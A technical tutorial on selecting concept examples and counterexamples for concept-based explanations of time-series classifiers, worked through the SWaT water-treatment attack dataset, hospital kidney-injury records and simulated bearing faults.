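SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore, is a good example of the contrast with normal operation because its owners recorded both ordinary running and attacks on individual valves. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes a plant that purifies about five gallons of water per minute in six stages, starting with a tank of raw water. The plant ran continuously for 11 days, and the recording has 946,722 rows and 51 channels. The plant ran undisturbed for the first seven days. Over the other four, the researchers launched 36 attacks, 26 of which manipulated a single point in a single stage.

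### Picking the attack

In this example, the concept is "inlet valve forced open". The valve, MV-101, lets water into the raw-water tank. A pump, P-101, moves the water to the second stage, and a sensor, LIT-101, measures the tank's level. The controller normally closes the valve once the tank is full enough, but an attacker holds it open. The network takes 200-second windows as input and outputs a score for the class "attack".

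Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while iTrust, the centre that runs the testbed, lists 41 on its web page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Published papers don't all number the attacks the same way. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) also found one attack in the data whose start and end times matched no entry on the official list. An analyst should therefore identify an attack by its target and timestamps, then plot the valve and the tank level to confirm it.

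The next check is whether the network flags this attack at all. *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) compares three early detectors attack by attack. All three had zero recall on the attack that targeted only MV-101, and none exceeded 0.035 on any of the four attacks that targeted a single other valve. The neural detector in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) also missed attacks that caused abnormal actuator movements. A newer network, or one trained on labelled attacks, may do better. But if the network gives the chosen attack a low score, there is no detection for a "valve forced open" vector to explain.

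*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* reports that one SWaT attack lasted 598 minutes and every other lasted less than 30. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) counts 54,621 attack seconds in total, so the longest attack accounts for about two thirds of the attack time. A TCAV score computed on randomly drawn attack windows would mostly reflect the network's response to that one attack. Taking the same number of windows from each attack avoids this.

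### What counts as normal

The data file labels every second outside a logged attack as normal. That label is too broad for a contrast set, so the analyst should write a stricter definition before looking at any scores. In this example, normal could mean that the plant has finished starting up, all stages are running under automatic control, nobody is doing maintenance, and the tank levels have returned to their usual cycle since the last attack. Writing the definition down lets a plant engineer object to it and stops the analyst from adjusting the contrast set until the score looks right.

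The first data to remove are from start-up. Goh and colleagues emptied all the tanks before recording, and the first tank then took about five hours to fill, while the tanks in the third and fourth stages took about six. During those hours water flowed steadily into the first tank, so the inlet valve was open far longer than usual. Keeping the start-up period in the contrast set would add many windows that treat a long-open valve as normal, even though they are close to the concept itself.

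The first release of the normal record began with 30 minutes in which staff were draining a tank, which iTrust describes as maintenance outside normal operation. The level reading changed although the plant recorded no flow in or out, a mismatch that would look like a fault at any other time. A later release omits those 30 minutes. Hong and Hur appear to have used that release, since their 495,000 seconds of normal data are almost exactly 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) shorter than the normal record would be in the full dataset.

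The recovery period after an attack is harder to remove because nobody logged when it ended. In one attack, the researchers shut off pump P-101 and held the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The plant didn't settle until nearly two hours later. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) shows a similarly slow return after an attack meant to drain the same tank. The file labels these hours as normal even though they contain the attacks' effects. Using them as counterexamples would cancel part of what the analyst wants the vector to represent.

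Excluding data from just before and after each attack keeps recovery periods out of the contrast set and allows for errors in the logged times. For SWaT, excluding ten minutes before and two hours after would be reasonable. Some attacks were only ten minutes apart, so all the data between them is excluded. An attack that began while the plant was recovering from another is also a poor source of concept examples, because its windows show both events.

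There is enough data to do this. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* counts 395,298 normal seconds in the attack period, or about 110 hours. Two of the attacks ran together, so there are 35 separate events. Their gaps remove at most 76 hours, leaving at least 34, enough for roughly 600 non-overlapping windows of 200 seconds. The analyst should cut windows from each remaining stretch separately, because joining the stretches first would create windows in which the tank level jumps between values recorded at different times.

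### Keeping the date out of the vector

The seven undisturbed days are a poor source of counterexamples, even though no attack can have contaminated them. Every attack happened later, so a vector computed from attack windows and windows from those days also represents the difference between the two periods.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that readings from SWaT's chemical analysers, which measure properties such as acidity and conductivity, drifted by up to 18 times their usual spread between the normal record and the attack record. The paper attributes the drift to used-up reagents and fouled probes, not to the attacks. If a channel's readings follow a bell curve and drift by only 6 standard deviations, a threshold halfway between the two averages sorts seconds into the right period with 99.9% accuracy.

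The network may have learned the same shortcut in training. Attacks take up 5.8% of the seconds in the whole recording, 12.1% in the attack period alone, and none in the first week. So a network trained on all the data can improve its predictions by raising its attack score whenever the analysers have drifted.

Together, the two effects can produce a convincing but false result. Suppose forcing the valve open adds 2 to one number in the activation, and drift adds 6 to another. The network's attack score doesn't depend on the first number and rises slightly with the second, so its gradient is (0, 0.1). With counterexamples from the first week, the difference of means is (2, 6) and the sensitivity is 0.6. The TCAV score is 1, and the analyst concludes that the network detects that the valve was forced open. With undisturbed windows from the day of the attack, the difference of means is (2,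 0) and the sensitivity is 0.

Another water dataset shows how much a classifier can depend on when its data were recorded. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) reports a macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally, of 0.976 when training and test samples were drawn at random from the same hours. The score fell to 0.341 when the same classifier was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Slow drift may not explain the whole drop, because random splitting also puts near-identical neighbouring samples in both the training and test sets.

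Kravchik and Shabtai offer a simple way to find the channels that changed. For each one, they measure the area between its cumulative distributions in the two periods:

$$A = \int |F_1(x) - F_2(x)| \, dx ,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of readings at or below $x$. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, $A$ is simply the size of the shift. After scaling all channels to the range from 0 to 1, Kravchik and Shabtai found that many differed greatly between the two records. The level of the first tank had nearly the same distribution in both, while a conductivity analyser in the second stage had a very different one.

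They dropped the unstable channels before training their detectors. An analyst with a finished network can't do that, because the network already takes those channels as input, but the analyst can use the same measure to vet counterexamples. If $A$ is large between a candidate pool and the undisturbed windows nearest the attack, the pool comes from a different state of the plant.

Drift continues during the attack days, so it helps to take counterexamples from both before and after the attack. If a sensor drifts at a steady rate and the counterexamples' average time matches that of the attack, the drift cancels out of the difference of means. iTrust also offers later recordings without attacks, including six days from 2017 and 105 hours from December 2023. Adding them would enlarge the contrast set, but the vector would then also reflect years of wear and repairs. For most of the 2023 run,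 SWaT operated in a "CrossOver" mode with a second testbed instead of in its own closed loop.

### Listing the operating regimes

Normal operation includes many states, even on a single day. The first stage alone has four, because the valve can be open or closed while the pump is on or off. The tank fills when the valve is open and the pump is off, and it drains when the valve is closed and the pump is on.

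The analyst also needs data from the preceding minutes to tell whether a given state is normal. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), the controller starts pump P-101 when the level in a later tank falls to a lower limit and stops it when the level reaches an upper one. Between those limits, the pump may properly be on or off, depending on which limit the water reached last.

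Nobody logs these regimes for the whole plant, so the analyst has to reconstruct them. The recorded states of valves and pumps give a first list that an engineer can check. Clustering the normal windows can reveal others. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) fitted clusters to SWaT's normal data and found that a standard criterion favoured 25 of them. Their silhouette was 0.29, where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means clear separation, so SWaT's regimes are far from cleanly separated. They are still more distinct than those of two other industrial testbeds, which scored below 0.1.

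Apartsin and Aperstein add that machines spend most of their time in a few regimes, which makes rare but normal states easy to mistake for faults. Random sampling reproduces this imbalance. If the attack happened in a regime that makes up 1% of the record, a random set of 100 windows would contain about one from that regime, and the vector would largely represent the regime rather than the attack.

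How the counterexamples divide among regimes can also change the meaning of the vector. Take a layer with two numbers, the first equal to 1 when the valve is open and the second equal to 1 when the tank is high. The attack windows average (1, 1). Normal operation consists of filling, with an open valve and a low tank (1, 0), and holding, with a closed valve and a high tank (0, 1). If a share $q$ of the counterexamples shows filling, the difference of means is

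$$v = (1, 1) - (q, \; 1 - q) = (1 - q, \; q) .$$

| Share of counterexamples showing filling | CAV before scaling | What it mostly represents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.1, 0.9) | "Tank high" |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | Both equally |
| 10% | (0.9, 0.1) | "Valve open" |

All three contrast sets contain only normal windows. But if an open valve raises the attack score by 1 and a high tank lowers it by 0.5, the sensitivity is $1 - 1.5q$, where $q$ is the fraction of the set that comes from filling. The sensitivity is negative when $q$ is more than two thirds.

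The analyst should therefore set a quota for each regime instead of letting the plant's schedule determine the shares. Which regimes belong in the set depends on the written concept. "Valve open although the tank is high" differs from filling in the tank level and from holding in the valve position, so equal quotas of filling and holding make sense. Stages that the attack doesn't affect, such as reverse osmosis, need only have the same mix of states in the concept set and the contrast set. If the filters were being cleaned during the attack, some of the counterexamples should come from cleaning cycles too.

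### Scaling and placing the windows

Networks for sensor data usually expect scaled inputs, so the contrast set needs the exact scaling used in training. Fitting a new scaler to the counterexamples gives them a different zero point. In the extreme case, centring each set on its own average removes every difference in average level between them, including the difference between a high tank level and a normal one.

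Channels that stay constant during normal operation need a separate check. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* counts 14 pump channels that are constant throughout SWaT's normal record but may change later. A scaler that divides each channel by its spread will divide a constant channel by a number close to zero. Nijsse and colleagues' scaler divided the values of six actuators by 0.00000001. With that divisor, a change of 1 in a pump's recorded state reaches the network as a change of 100 million, and a single window containing such a change can determine the direction of a CAV.

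Correcting the scaler and removing the drifting analysers raised the attack detector's F1 score from 0.27 to 0.756. The two changes were made together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. An analyst who finds this fault in a finished network should retrain the network. Correcting only the windows used for the CAV would test the network on inputs prepared differently from those it receives in use.

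Finally, the position of the event in the window should vary. If every concept window starts when the valve opens, the movement is always at the left edge, and a layer that retains position information can separate the sets by that alone. With 200-second windows, the analyst could place the start of the attack at a random point in the first 150 seconds. This leaves at least 50 seconds of the attack in each window, which matters because, as Goh and colleagues note, some attacks take effect only after a delay. Counterexamples from the filling regime should include ordinary valve openings at equally varied points. After fitting the vector, the analyst should test whether position still affects the result.

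The resulting concept set still comes from one attack in one morning or afternoon. Hundreds of windows cut from that attack overlap heavily and provide far less evidence than hundreds of separate events would.

### The "TCAV 101" experiment

The blog post *TCAV 101* reports an attempt to apply TCAV to SWaT, using code from graham's *falcon_tcav* (2020). It treats attacks as concepts and tests a network that predicts whether an attack is under way. The example code uses attacks 10 and 11 as the concept but doesn't describe them. It fits a CAV at each layer and computes TCAV scores for the normal and attack classes.

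To balance the two sets, the code takes a concept window at every second but spaces the counterexample windows further apart. The spacing is the number of counterexample rows divided by the number of concept rows. If two nine-minute attacks were contrasted with all the normal seconds of the attack period, the code would take one counterexample window about every six minutes.

This is a reasonable way to get equal numbers from a long recording, and it gives a more varied set than a single block of consecutive windows, but it matches the sets only in size. Each regime appears in proportion to the time the plant spent in it, which fixes the share $q$ above by accident. Evenly spaced windows may also line up with the plant's cycle and sample it repeatedly at the same point. The post doesn't show the function that selects the counterexamples, so it's unclear whether they include the first week,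 the start-up or the recovery periods.

The code uses the gradient of the loss, a measure of error that falls as the probability of the correct class rises, instead of the gradient of the class score. It also reverses the CAV, which then points towards the counterexamples. The two reversals cancel, so a positive value still means that a step towards the concept makes the window's correct class more probable. However, when the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss can round to zero. The code counts zero as not positive, which could lower the scores for these windows.

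A more serious weakness is that the code computes sensitivities on the same windows it used to fit the vector. If the counterexamples contain no attacks, the score for the attack class covers only attacks 10 and 11, so it can't show whether the concept matters for attacks in general. Quirks of individual windows can affect both the vector and the gradient, and there are no held-out windows to test whether the classifier learned a pattern that recurs.

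The post gives no numbers. It describes sensitivities that peaked unexpectedly in both early and late layers instead of rising or falling steadily with depth, and patterns that varied between network designs. It reports no repeated runs with new counterexamples and no significance test.

A late peak is weak evidence under these conditions. The last layer the code tests feeds directly into the output layer. If the output layer is linear, the score for the attack class can only be 0 or 1, apart from rounding, and a meaningless vector would score 1 about half the time. A vector that copies the network's own attack label would also score highly there. In early layers, the classifier could be separating the sets by date or regime, which are both easy to read from the raw channels.

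The experiment shows that the procedure runs on windows with many channels and gives scores that vary by layer. It can't show which layers respond to the attacks, or whether any do. The post calls the results "promising" in one place and "mixed" in another, and "mixed" is more accurate. Repeating the experiment with 50 contrast sets, and comparing normal windows against other normal windows 50 times, would show whether the peaks are higher than chance would produce.

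### When no single plane separates the fault from normal operation

A valve is also in the wrong position if it stays closed while the tank runs empty. Suppose the concept is "valve in the wrong position" and its examples cover both faults equally. In the two-number layer, the faults lie at (1, 1) and (0, 0), while normal operation lies at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both sets average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero. A linear classifier can put at most three of the four groups on the correct side of its boundary, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

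Computing one CAV per regime solves this. When the tank level is high, subtracting normal operation from the fault gives (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), or "valve open". When it is low, the result is (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0), or "valve closed". Because the two vectors are opposites, the analyst uses each one only for attack windows from its own regime. The scores are also reported separately, since an average would hide that a network detects one fault and misses the other. The main obstacle is a shortage of data, because each regime needs its own concept examples and SWaT has few attacks on any one valve.

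Another option is to compute the CAV at a later layer. If the output layer is linear and the network detects both faults reliably, a plane in the last hidden layer must separate the activations for both faults from those for normal operation. But that plane is the network's boundary between "attack" and "normal", so a CAV computed there may only copy the class label.

In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed replacing the vector with a region. They argue that training gives a network no reason to separate a concept with a plane. For example, a network can tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart without putting the striped animals on one side of a plane. They assume only that examples with and without the concept form different clusters. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the method as a generalisation of CAVs.

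The method measures how close an activation $a$ is to each set of examples. With $n$ concept examples $x_i$ and $n$ counterexamples $z_i$, the concept density is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa\big(a, f(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa\big(a, f(z_i)\big) ,$$

where the kernel $\kappa$ is a function that is large for nearby activations and small for distant ones. A common choice is $\kappa(a, a') = e^{-\gamma^2 \|a - a'\|^2}$, in which $\gamma$ sets how quickly closeness fades. With $\gamma = 1$ and one example per group, the valve case gives a density of about 0.20 at both faults and −0.20 at both normal states, so its sign sorts all four correctly. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with such a kernel, which draws a curved boundary and doesn't need to compare each new input with every example.

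"Concept Activation Regions" defines a counterpart to the TCAV score called the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept's region. One of the paper's three tests used time-series data from ECG recordings, with each input a single heartbeat of 187 time steps. A network with three convolutional layers labelled each beat as normal or abnormal, and the concepts were four kinds of abnormal beat. For each concept, the researchers trained a concept classifier on 200 examples and 200 counterexamples from the training data, tested it on 100 other beats, and repeated this 10 times with new sets. Curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones, especially in deeper layers. Those layers have fewer numbers per activation, which makes it harder for a plane to separate the 200 examples from the 200 counterexamples.

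They also compared both scores with the true proportion of examples in each class that showed each concept. For the heartbeats, the correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV. This is evidence that the regions detect concepts well, but the comparison favours TCAR because TCAR estimates how common a concept is within a class, not whether it affects the class score. If every alarm window showed a stuck valve and the network ignored valves, an accurate region would still give a TCAR score near 1. The heartbeat correlation was also calculated from only eight pairs of class and concept.

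An appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) also describes how to measure influence. The density gradient, $\nabla \rho(a)$, points towards activations where the concept is denser, so it can replace the CAV in the sensitivity formula. This local vector differs from input to input. In the valve example, it is about (−0.23, 0.23) at filling (1, 0), because either closing the valve or raising the level would produce a fault. At holding (0, 1), it is the opposite, (0.23, −0.23). Far from all the examples, the gradient shrinks almost to zero and its sign becomes unreliable.

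The analyst also has to choose a kernel, and the appendix recommends comparing several on held-out examples. In one test on handwritten digits, a kernel that fitted its training examples perfectly did worse on new ones than the kernel given above. A curved boundary can fit drift, regimes or start-up effects more closely than a plane can, so the contrast set still needs the same exclusions and quotas. The held-out windows should come from different attacks where possible.

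In the digit test, accuracy stopped improving beyond about 200 examples per set. None of the studies discussed here has computed concept activation regions for an industrial plant. Apartsin and Aperstein found 25 regimes in SWaT, so 200 counterexamples spread evenly over them would give only eight per regime.

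## Removing confounders with matched and edited counterexamples

Quotas keep the vector from encoding the operating regime, but a condition usually occurs alongside other differences too, such as an ageing machine or a sicker patient. Anything other than the concept that differs systematically between examples and counterexamples is a confounder. One way to remove confounders is matching, which means choosing real counterexamples that resemble the concept examples in everything recorded except the concept. The other is editing, which produces two versions of one signal, with and without the concept.

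### A test with a known answer

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Loreaux and colleagues matched patients to build CAVs from hospital data. They first tested their version of TCAV on 10,000 synthetic series, each with 10 channels of Gaussian noise over 100 time steps. Each of two concepts could appear from a random step onwards, adding a sine wave to its own five channels and switching on its own label. A recurrent network, which read each series step by step and carried a memory forward, predicted the two labels with 95% accuracy.

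Noise is the normal background of these series, so series without the sine wave are suitable counterexamples. The researchers took a window from the step where the concept appeared to 25 steps later, and used its activations in three ways:

- **End only.** Each series contributes the activation at the last step of the window.
- **Every step.** Each step in the window counts as a separate example.
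- **Change.** Each series contributes its activation at the end minus its activation at the start.

The classifiers were 85–95% accurate using only the activation at the end, 89–93% using the activations at every step, and 70–76% using the change from start to end. Subtracting the starting activation is a simple way to remove some confounders, because it removes much of what stays constant in a series, such as a patient's age. But it also combines the random fluctuations from both moments. If these are independent and equally large, the variance of the noise doubles, which may explain the lower accuracy.

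All three versions gave similar concept sensitivities. Moving towards a concept affected only that concept's label, and the sensitivity became clearly positive when the concept appeared. This is a good check of the procedure, but it was easy because the two concepts used separate channels and occurred independently, leaving no confounders to remove.

### Matching hospital patients

The hospital data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, and covered 47,296 adults. The researchers divided each stay into hours, and each hour had 70,770 possible values, most of them missing. Their network predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Given one hour that preceded an injury and one that didn't, it assigned a higher risk to the first about 80% of the time.

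They tested four concepts:

| Concept | Concept examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Patients with normal kidneys who later reached stage 2 of 3 | Patients with no recorded injury |
| NSAIDs | Normal kidneys, then an NSAID, then injury | Normal kidneys, then injury without an NSAID |
| Antibiotics | Normal kidneys, then an antibiotic, then injury | Normal kidneys, then injury without an antibiotic |
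| Sex | Women who developed kidney injury | Men who developed kidney injury |

NSAIDs are painkillers, such as naproxen, that can harm the kidneys. Antibiotics were used as a proxy for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that also puts the kidneys at risk. The "kidney injury" concept was deliberately the same as what the network predicts, to check that the method could find an effect that must exist.

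Mincu and colleagues used equal numbers of patients in both groups and matched them on age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and whether the patient died in hospital. For patients without an injury, a randomly chosen hour took the place of the time of injury. The distance between a concept patient $a$ and a candidate control $b$ was

$$d(a, b) = \sum_j \frac{|a_j - b_j|}{s_j} ,$$

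where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data. The researchers then used the Munkres algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the controls with the smallest total distance.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare characteristics. A yes/no feature that applies to a share $p$ of patients has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A mismatch in sex therefore adds 2 to the distance if half the patients are women, while a mismatch in survival adds 3.3 if one patient in ten dies.

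### Three cases and four candidates

Suppose three patients received a drug and four didn't, and an analyst matches them on age and on the day when the injury began. The standard deviations are 10 years and 2 days. Case A is 70 and candidate 1 is 66, with injuries on days 6 and 5, so their distance is 4/10 + 1/2 = 0.9. The full set of distances is:

| | Candidate 1 (66, day 5) | Candidate 2 (77, day 7) | Candidate 3 (46, day 1) | Candidate 4 (30, day 10) |
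|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (70, day 6) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Case B (62, day 4) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Case C (48, day 2) | 3.3 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

If each case in turn takes the closest remaining candidate, A takes candidate 1, B is left with candidate 2, and C takes candidate 3, for a total distance of 0.9 + 3.0 + 0.7 = 4.6. Matching A with candidate 2 and B with candidate 1 reduces the total to 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.8, the lowest possible. This example has only 24 possible assignments, but with dozens of patients there are too many to try, so the analyst needs an algorithm.

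The cases have an average age of 60 and an average injury day of 4. All four candidates together average 54.75 years and day 5.75, while the three chosen ones average 63 years and day 4.3. Matching reduced both differences but did not remove them. The remaining three-year age difference will still affect the vector if the layer encodes age.

In this example, both assignments select the same three controls, so they give the same CAV. Once the analyst has chosen the controls, it doesn't matter who is paired with whom, because for any pairing $\pi$

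$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( c_i - z_{\pi(i)} \right) = \mu_c - \mu_n ,$$

where $c_i$ and $z_i$ are the activations of the cases and controls. Matching changes the vector only by leaving candidates out, so it needs a pool of candidates larger than the concept set.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) finds the direction for a change such as "two" to "three" by pairing two equally large sets of images to minimize the total distance between paired activations, then averaging the differences. Any other pairing of the same images would have given the same average, so the pairing affects only how closely the individual differences agree with that average.

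### Keeping the outcome out of the vector

The predicted outcome can also be a confounder. If most concept examples belong to one class and most counterexamples to another, the vector partly encodes the class label, and moving activations along it raises the first class's score whether or not the concept affects the prediction.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed this with pictures of a single bar, which a network classified as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Despite this correlation, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only the colour of a bar. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. When both classes had equal numbers of red and green bars, TCAV correctly showed that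 colour had no effect.

A difference of means shows how this can happen. Let $\ell$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let $p_c$ and $p_n$ be the shares of concept examples and counterexamples that belong to the class under test. Then

$$v = k + (p_c - p_n)\,\ell ,$$

where $k$ is the concept's own contribution, as before. If the classes are equally common, 90% of the green bars are vertical, as are 10% of the red ones, so the vector for "green" contains 0.8 times $\ell$. The network ignores colour, so moving along $k$ has no effect on the "vertical" score. Moving along $\ell$ raises it, and the TCAV score is 1.

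Healthy controls would have caused the same problem for the drug concept. Suppose one number in the activation records whether a patient received an NSAID, and another rises as the kidneys begin to fail. The average activation is (1, 2) for patients who received the drug and developed a kidney injury, and (0, 0) for healthy patients who did not receive it. If the network's risk score does not depend on the drug, its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity is 2, and the analyst concludes that the drug raises the score. Patients who developed an injury without the drug average (0, 2), and using them as controls gives a sensitivity of 0.

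Mincu and colleagues avoided this by filling both groups with only patients who later developed kidney injury. They note that including the same proportion of these patients in each group would also work. In a small simulation, Pahde and colleagues also took examples with and without the concept from a single class. Researchers studying heart rhythms rebuilt their vectors from one class only.

However, selecting patients by outcome can create a new difference between the groups. Patients who developed a kidney injury without the drug must have had some other cause. Suppose 20% of patients have sepsis, whether or not they receive the drug. The risk of injury is 10% for a patient with neither sepsis nor the drug. The drug adds 10 percentage points to that risk, and sepsis adds 40. Among the injured patients, 43% of those who received the drug have sepsis, compared with 56% of those who didn't.

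The "drug" vector then also contains −0.13 times the effect of sepsis. If sepsis raises the network's risk score four times as much as the drug does, the measured sensitivity to the drug drops to about 1 − 0.13 × 4 = 0.48, roughly half its true value. Among patients who stayed well, 11% of one group and 12% of the other have sepsis, so a vector built from these patients would contain almost none of the sepsis effect. Choosing both groups from them would keep the outcome constant with much less distortion, at least in this example.

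Mincu and colleagues present the drug concept as a relative CAV that captures the effect of NSAIDs compared with everything else that causes or accompanies kidney injury. This design is suitable for testing whether the network treats drug-related injuries differently from others, but less so for testing whether receiving the drug raises the predicted risk.

### Results for the four concepts

The researchers computed CAVs at each of the network's three recurrent layers. These are the accuracies when they used hours from the last day before the injury:

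| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 89% | 82% | 76% | Positive throughout |
| NSAIDs | 80% | 66% | 60% | Small, no clear pattern |
| Antibiotics | 61% | 65% | 63% | Some influence |
| Sex | 49% | 50% | 51% | No significant vector |

The concept "kidney injury" passed its check, since the sensitivity was positive for all the patients and times considered. But a vector built from the end of the window alone didn't transfer well to new patients. It recognised only about 30% of the hours in the stays of those with an injury, compared with about 40% for the vector built from the change. The researchers suspect that both vectors fitted the moment of injury too closely. The test was also harsh, because it counted every hour of those stays as "kidney injury", including hours when the kidneys still worked normally.

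The classifiers for NSAIDs were better than chance, but their accuracy fell to between 55% and 65% on new patients' complete stays. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the drug had little effect on the predictions because the vector may not represent the drug properly or the network may make little use of it. They also had no information on whether the drug caused any particular injury. The imbalance in other causes, such as sepsis, could also explain the small effect. With only 65 patients in each group when each patient contributed a single change in activation, these explanations would be hard to tell apart.

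For sex, no version of the vector was significantly better than chance. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the windows badly placed.

### What matching leaves behind

Matching removes only recorded differences. A doctor may prescribe a painkiller for pain after surgery, and may avoid NSAIDs in patients whose kidneys already seem weak. None of the five matched features captures either reason. Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that a missed confounder can produce a significant CAV. They mention matching on propensity scores, which summarise how likely each patient was to receive the drug. These scores also depend on what is in the record.

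Features that the concept may affect are better left out of the match. Length of stay and death in hospital are known only after the injury, and the drug may affect both. If NSAIDs tended to cause milder injuries, matching on death would also select controls with mild injuries and remove part of the difference due to the drug. For a stuck valve, it is reasonable to match on load, season and time since maintenance, which precede the fault, but not on the length of the resulting alarm.

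Every added feature also reduces the number of suitable controls. If five independent yes/no features each divide the record in half, only one window in 32 matches a given example on all five. The 34 hours of SWaT data left after the previous section's exclusions provide about 600 separate windows, so only about 19 would match. An analyst can keep more controls by matching first on features that affect the class score, since a difference that has no effect on the network's output does little to distort the result.

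Matching on activations instead, as Sonthalia and colleagues did, can control for differences that nobody recorded. It relies on the assumption that images with similar activations are similar in everything but the concept. When the pool is larger than the concept set, the method also tends to select counterexamples whose activations are already close to those of the concept examples, which could remove part of the concept's own contribution from the vector.

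### Editing one signal into two versions

Instead of searching for a similar window without the fault, an analyst can take one normal window and add the fault to it, or take a faulty one and remove it. With $n$ edited pairs, the vector is the average change in activation:

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ f(x_i^{+}) - f(x_i^{-}) \right] ,$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is the version with the concept and $x_i^{-}$ the version without it. Load, season and everything else in the window are the same in both versions, even if nobody recorded them.

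Edited pairs also give more precise vectors than two separate sets. Suppose an activation value has variance $\sigma^2$ in both the original and edited versions, with correlation $\rho$ between them. The average difference over $n$ pairs then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for two unrelated sets of $n$ examples. With a correlation of 0.95, 20 pairs are as precise as two unrelated sets of 400 examples each.

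With pairs, the analyst can measure a concept's effect without a vector. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average change in the network's output between the two versions in each pair, and for the coloured bars it was correctly zero. When only a linear layer follows the layer where the vector is computed, this change equals the sensitivity along the unscaled vector. The vector is still useful for finding which layers represent the concept and for detecting the concept in unedited recordings.

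In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) added static to the first second of one channel in ECG recordings, in one class only, to create a shortcut that a network could learn. The static is the concept, so the same recording without it is the natural counterexample.

Sensor faults are often easy to simulate by editing the data. To simulate a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, the analyst adds 2 to its channel, provided nothing else depends on the reading. A faulty valve is harder to simulate because it changes the process itself. For example, if 2 litres of water per second flow into a tank with a base of one square metre and 1 litre per second flows out, the level rises by 1 mm per second, or 200 mm over a 200-second window.

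An edit that shows the valve stuck closed must change other channels as well as the valve channel, or the window will show water flowing through a closed valve. The inflow must drop to zero and the level must fall by 200 mm, ending 400 mm below the original. If the level falls far enough for the controller to stop the outflow pump, the pump channel and the later stages must change too. A simulator of the plant would probably make these changes better than an analyst working by hand.

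Goyal and colleagues warn that it isn't always possible to change one concept without changing others, since some concepts exclude each other. Where they couldn't edit an image directly, they trained a generative model to produce the two versions. Such a model can learn the same confounding from its training data, for example by adding cars whenever it draws a bicycle.

Edits can also leave traces that the network detects. Pasting a stretch of one recording into another may create a jump at each join, and the vector would partly represent "contains a jump". To correct for this, the analyst can edit the counterexample in the same way but without adding the concept. For example, if the faulty stretch came from another day, the analyst pastes a normal stretch from that day into the counterexample. Both versions then have joins, so most of the trace cancels out.

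### Simulated bearing faults

Decker and colleagues avoided joins by simulating both sides of the contrast from scratch. A bearing holds a rotating shaft with a ring of balls between an inner and an outer ring. Whenever a ball hits a defect in one of the rings, the impact makes the surrounding parts vibrate briefly. The number of impacts per second shows which ring is damaged:

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left( 1 - \frac{d}{D} \cos\alpha \right) , \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left( 1 + \frac{d}{D} \cos\alpha \right) ,$$

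where $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the number of rotations per second, $d$ and $D$ the diameters of a ball and of the bearing, and $\alpha$ the contact angle. With 9 balls, 30 rotations per second, a diameter ratio of 0.2 and an angle of zero, a damaged outer ring causes 108 impacts per second and a damaged inner ring 162. In the shortest windows, a sixteenth of a second long, that is about 7 impacts compared with 10.

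The simulation adds a decaying wave for each impact, then adds background noise to the whole signal. Strength, pitch, decay time and noise level vary in both sets, while the impact frequency is fixed in the concept examples and random in the counterexamples.

If those random frequencies ranged from 50 to 300 impacts per second, the counterexamples would average 175, well above the 108 of the outer-ring examples. The vector would then partly represent having fewer impacts instead of having impacts at the fault frequency. Centring the range on the fault frequency would remove most of this difference.

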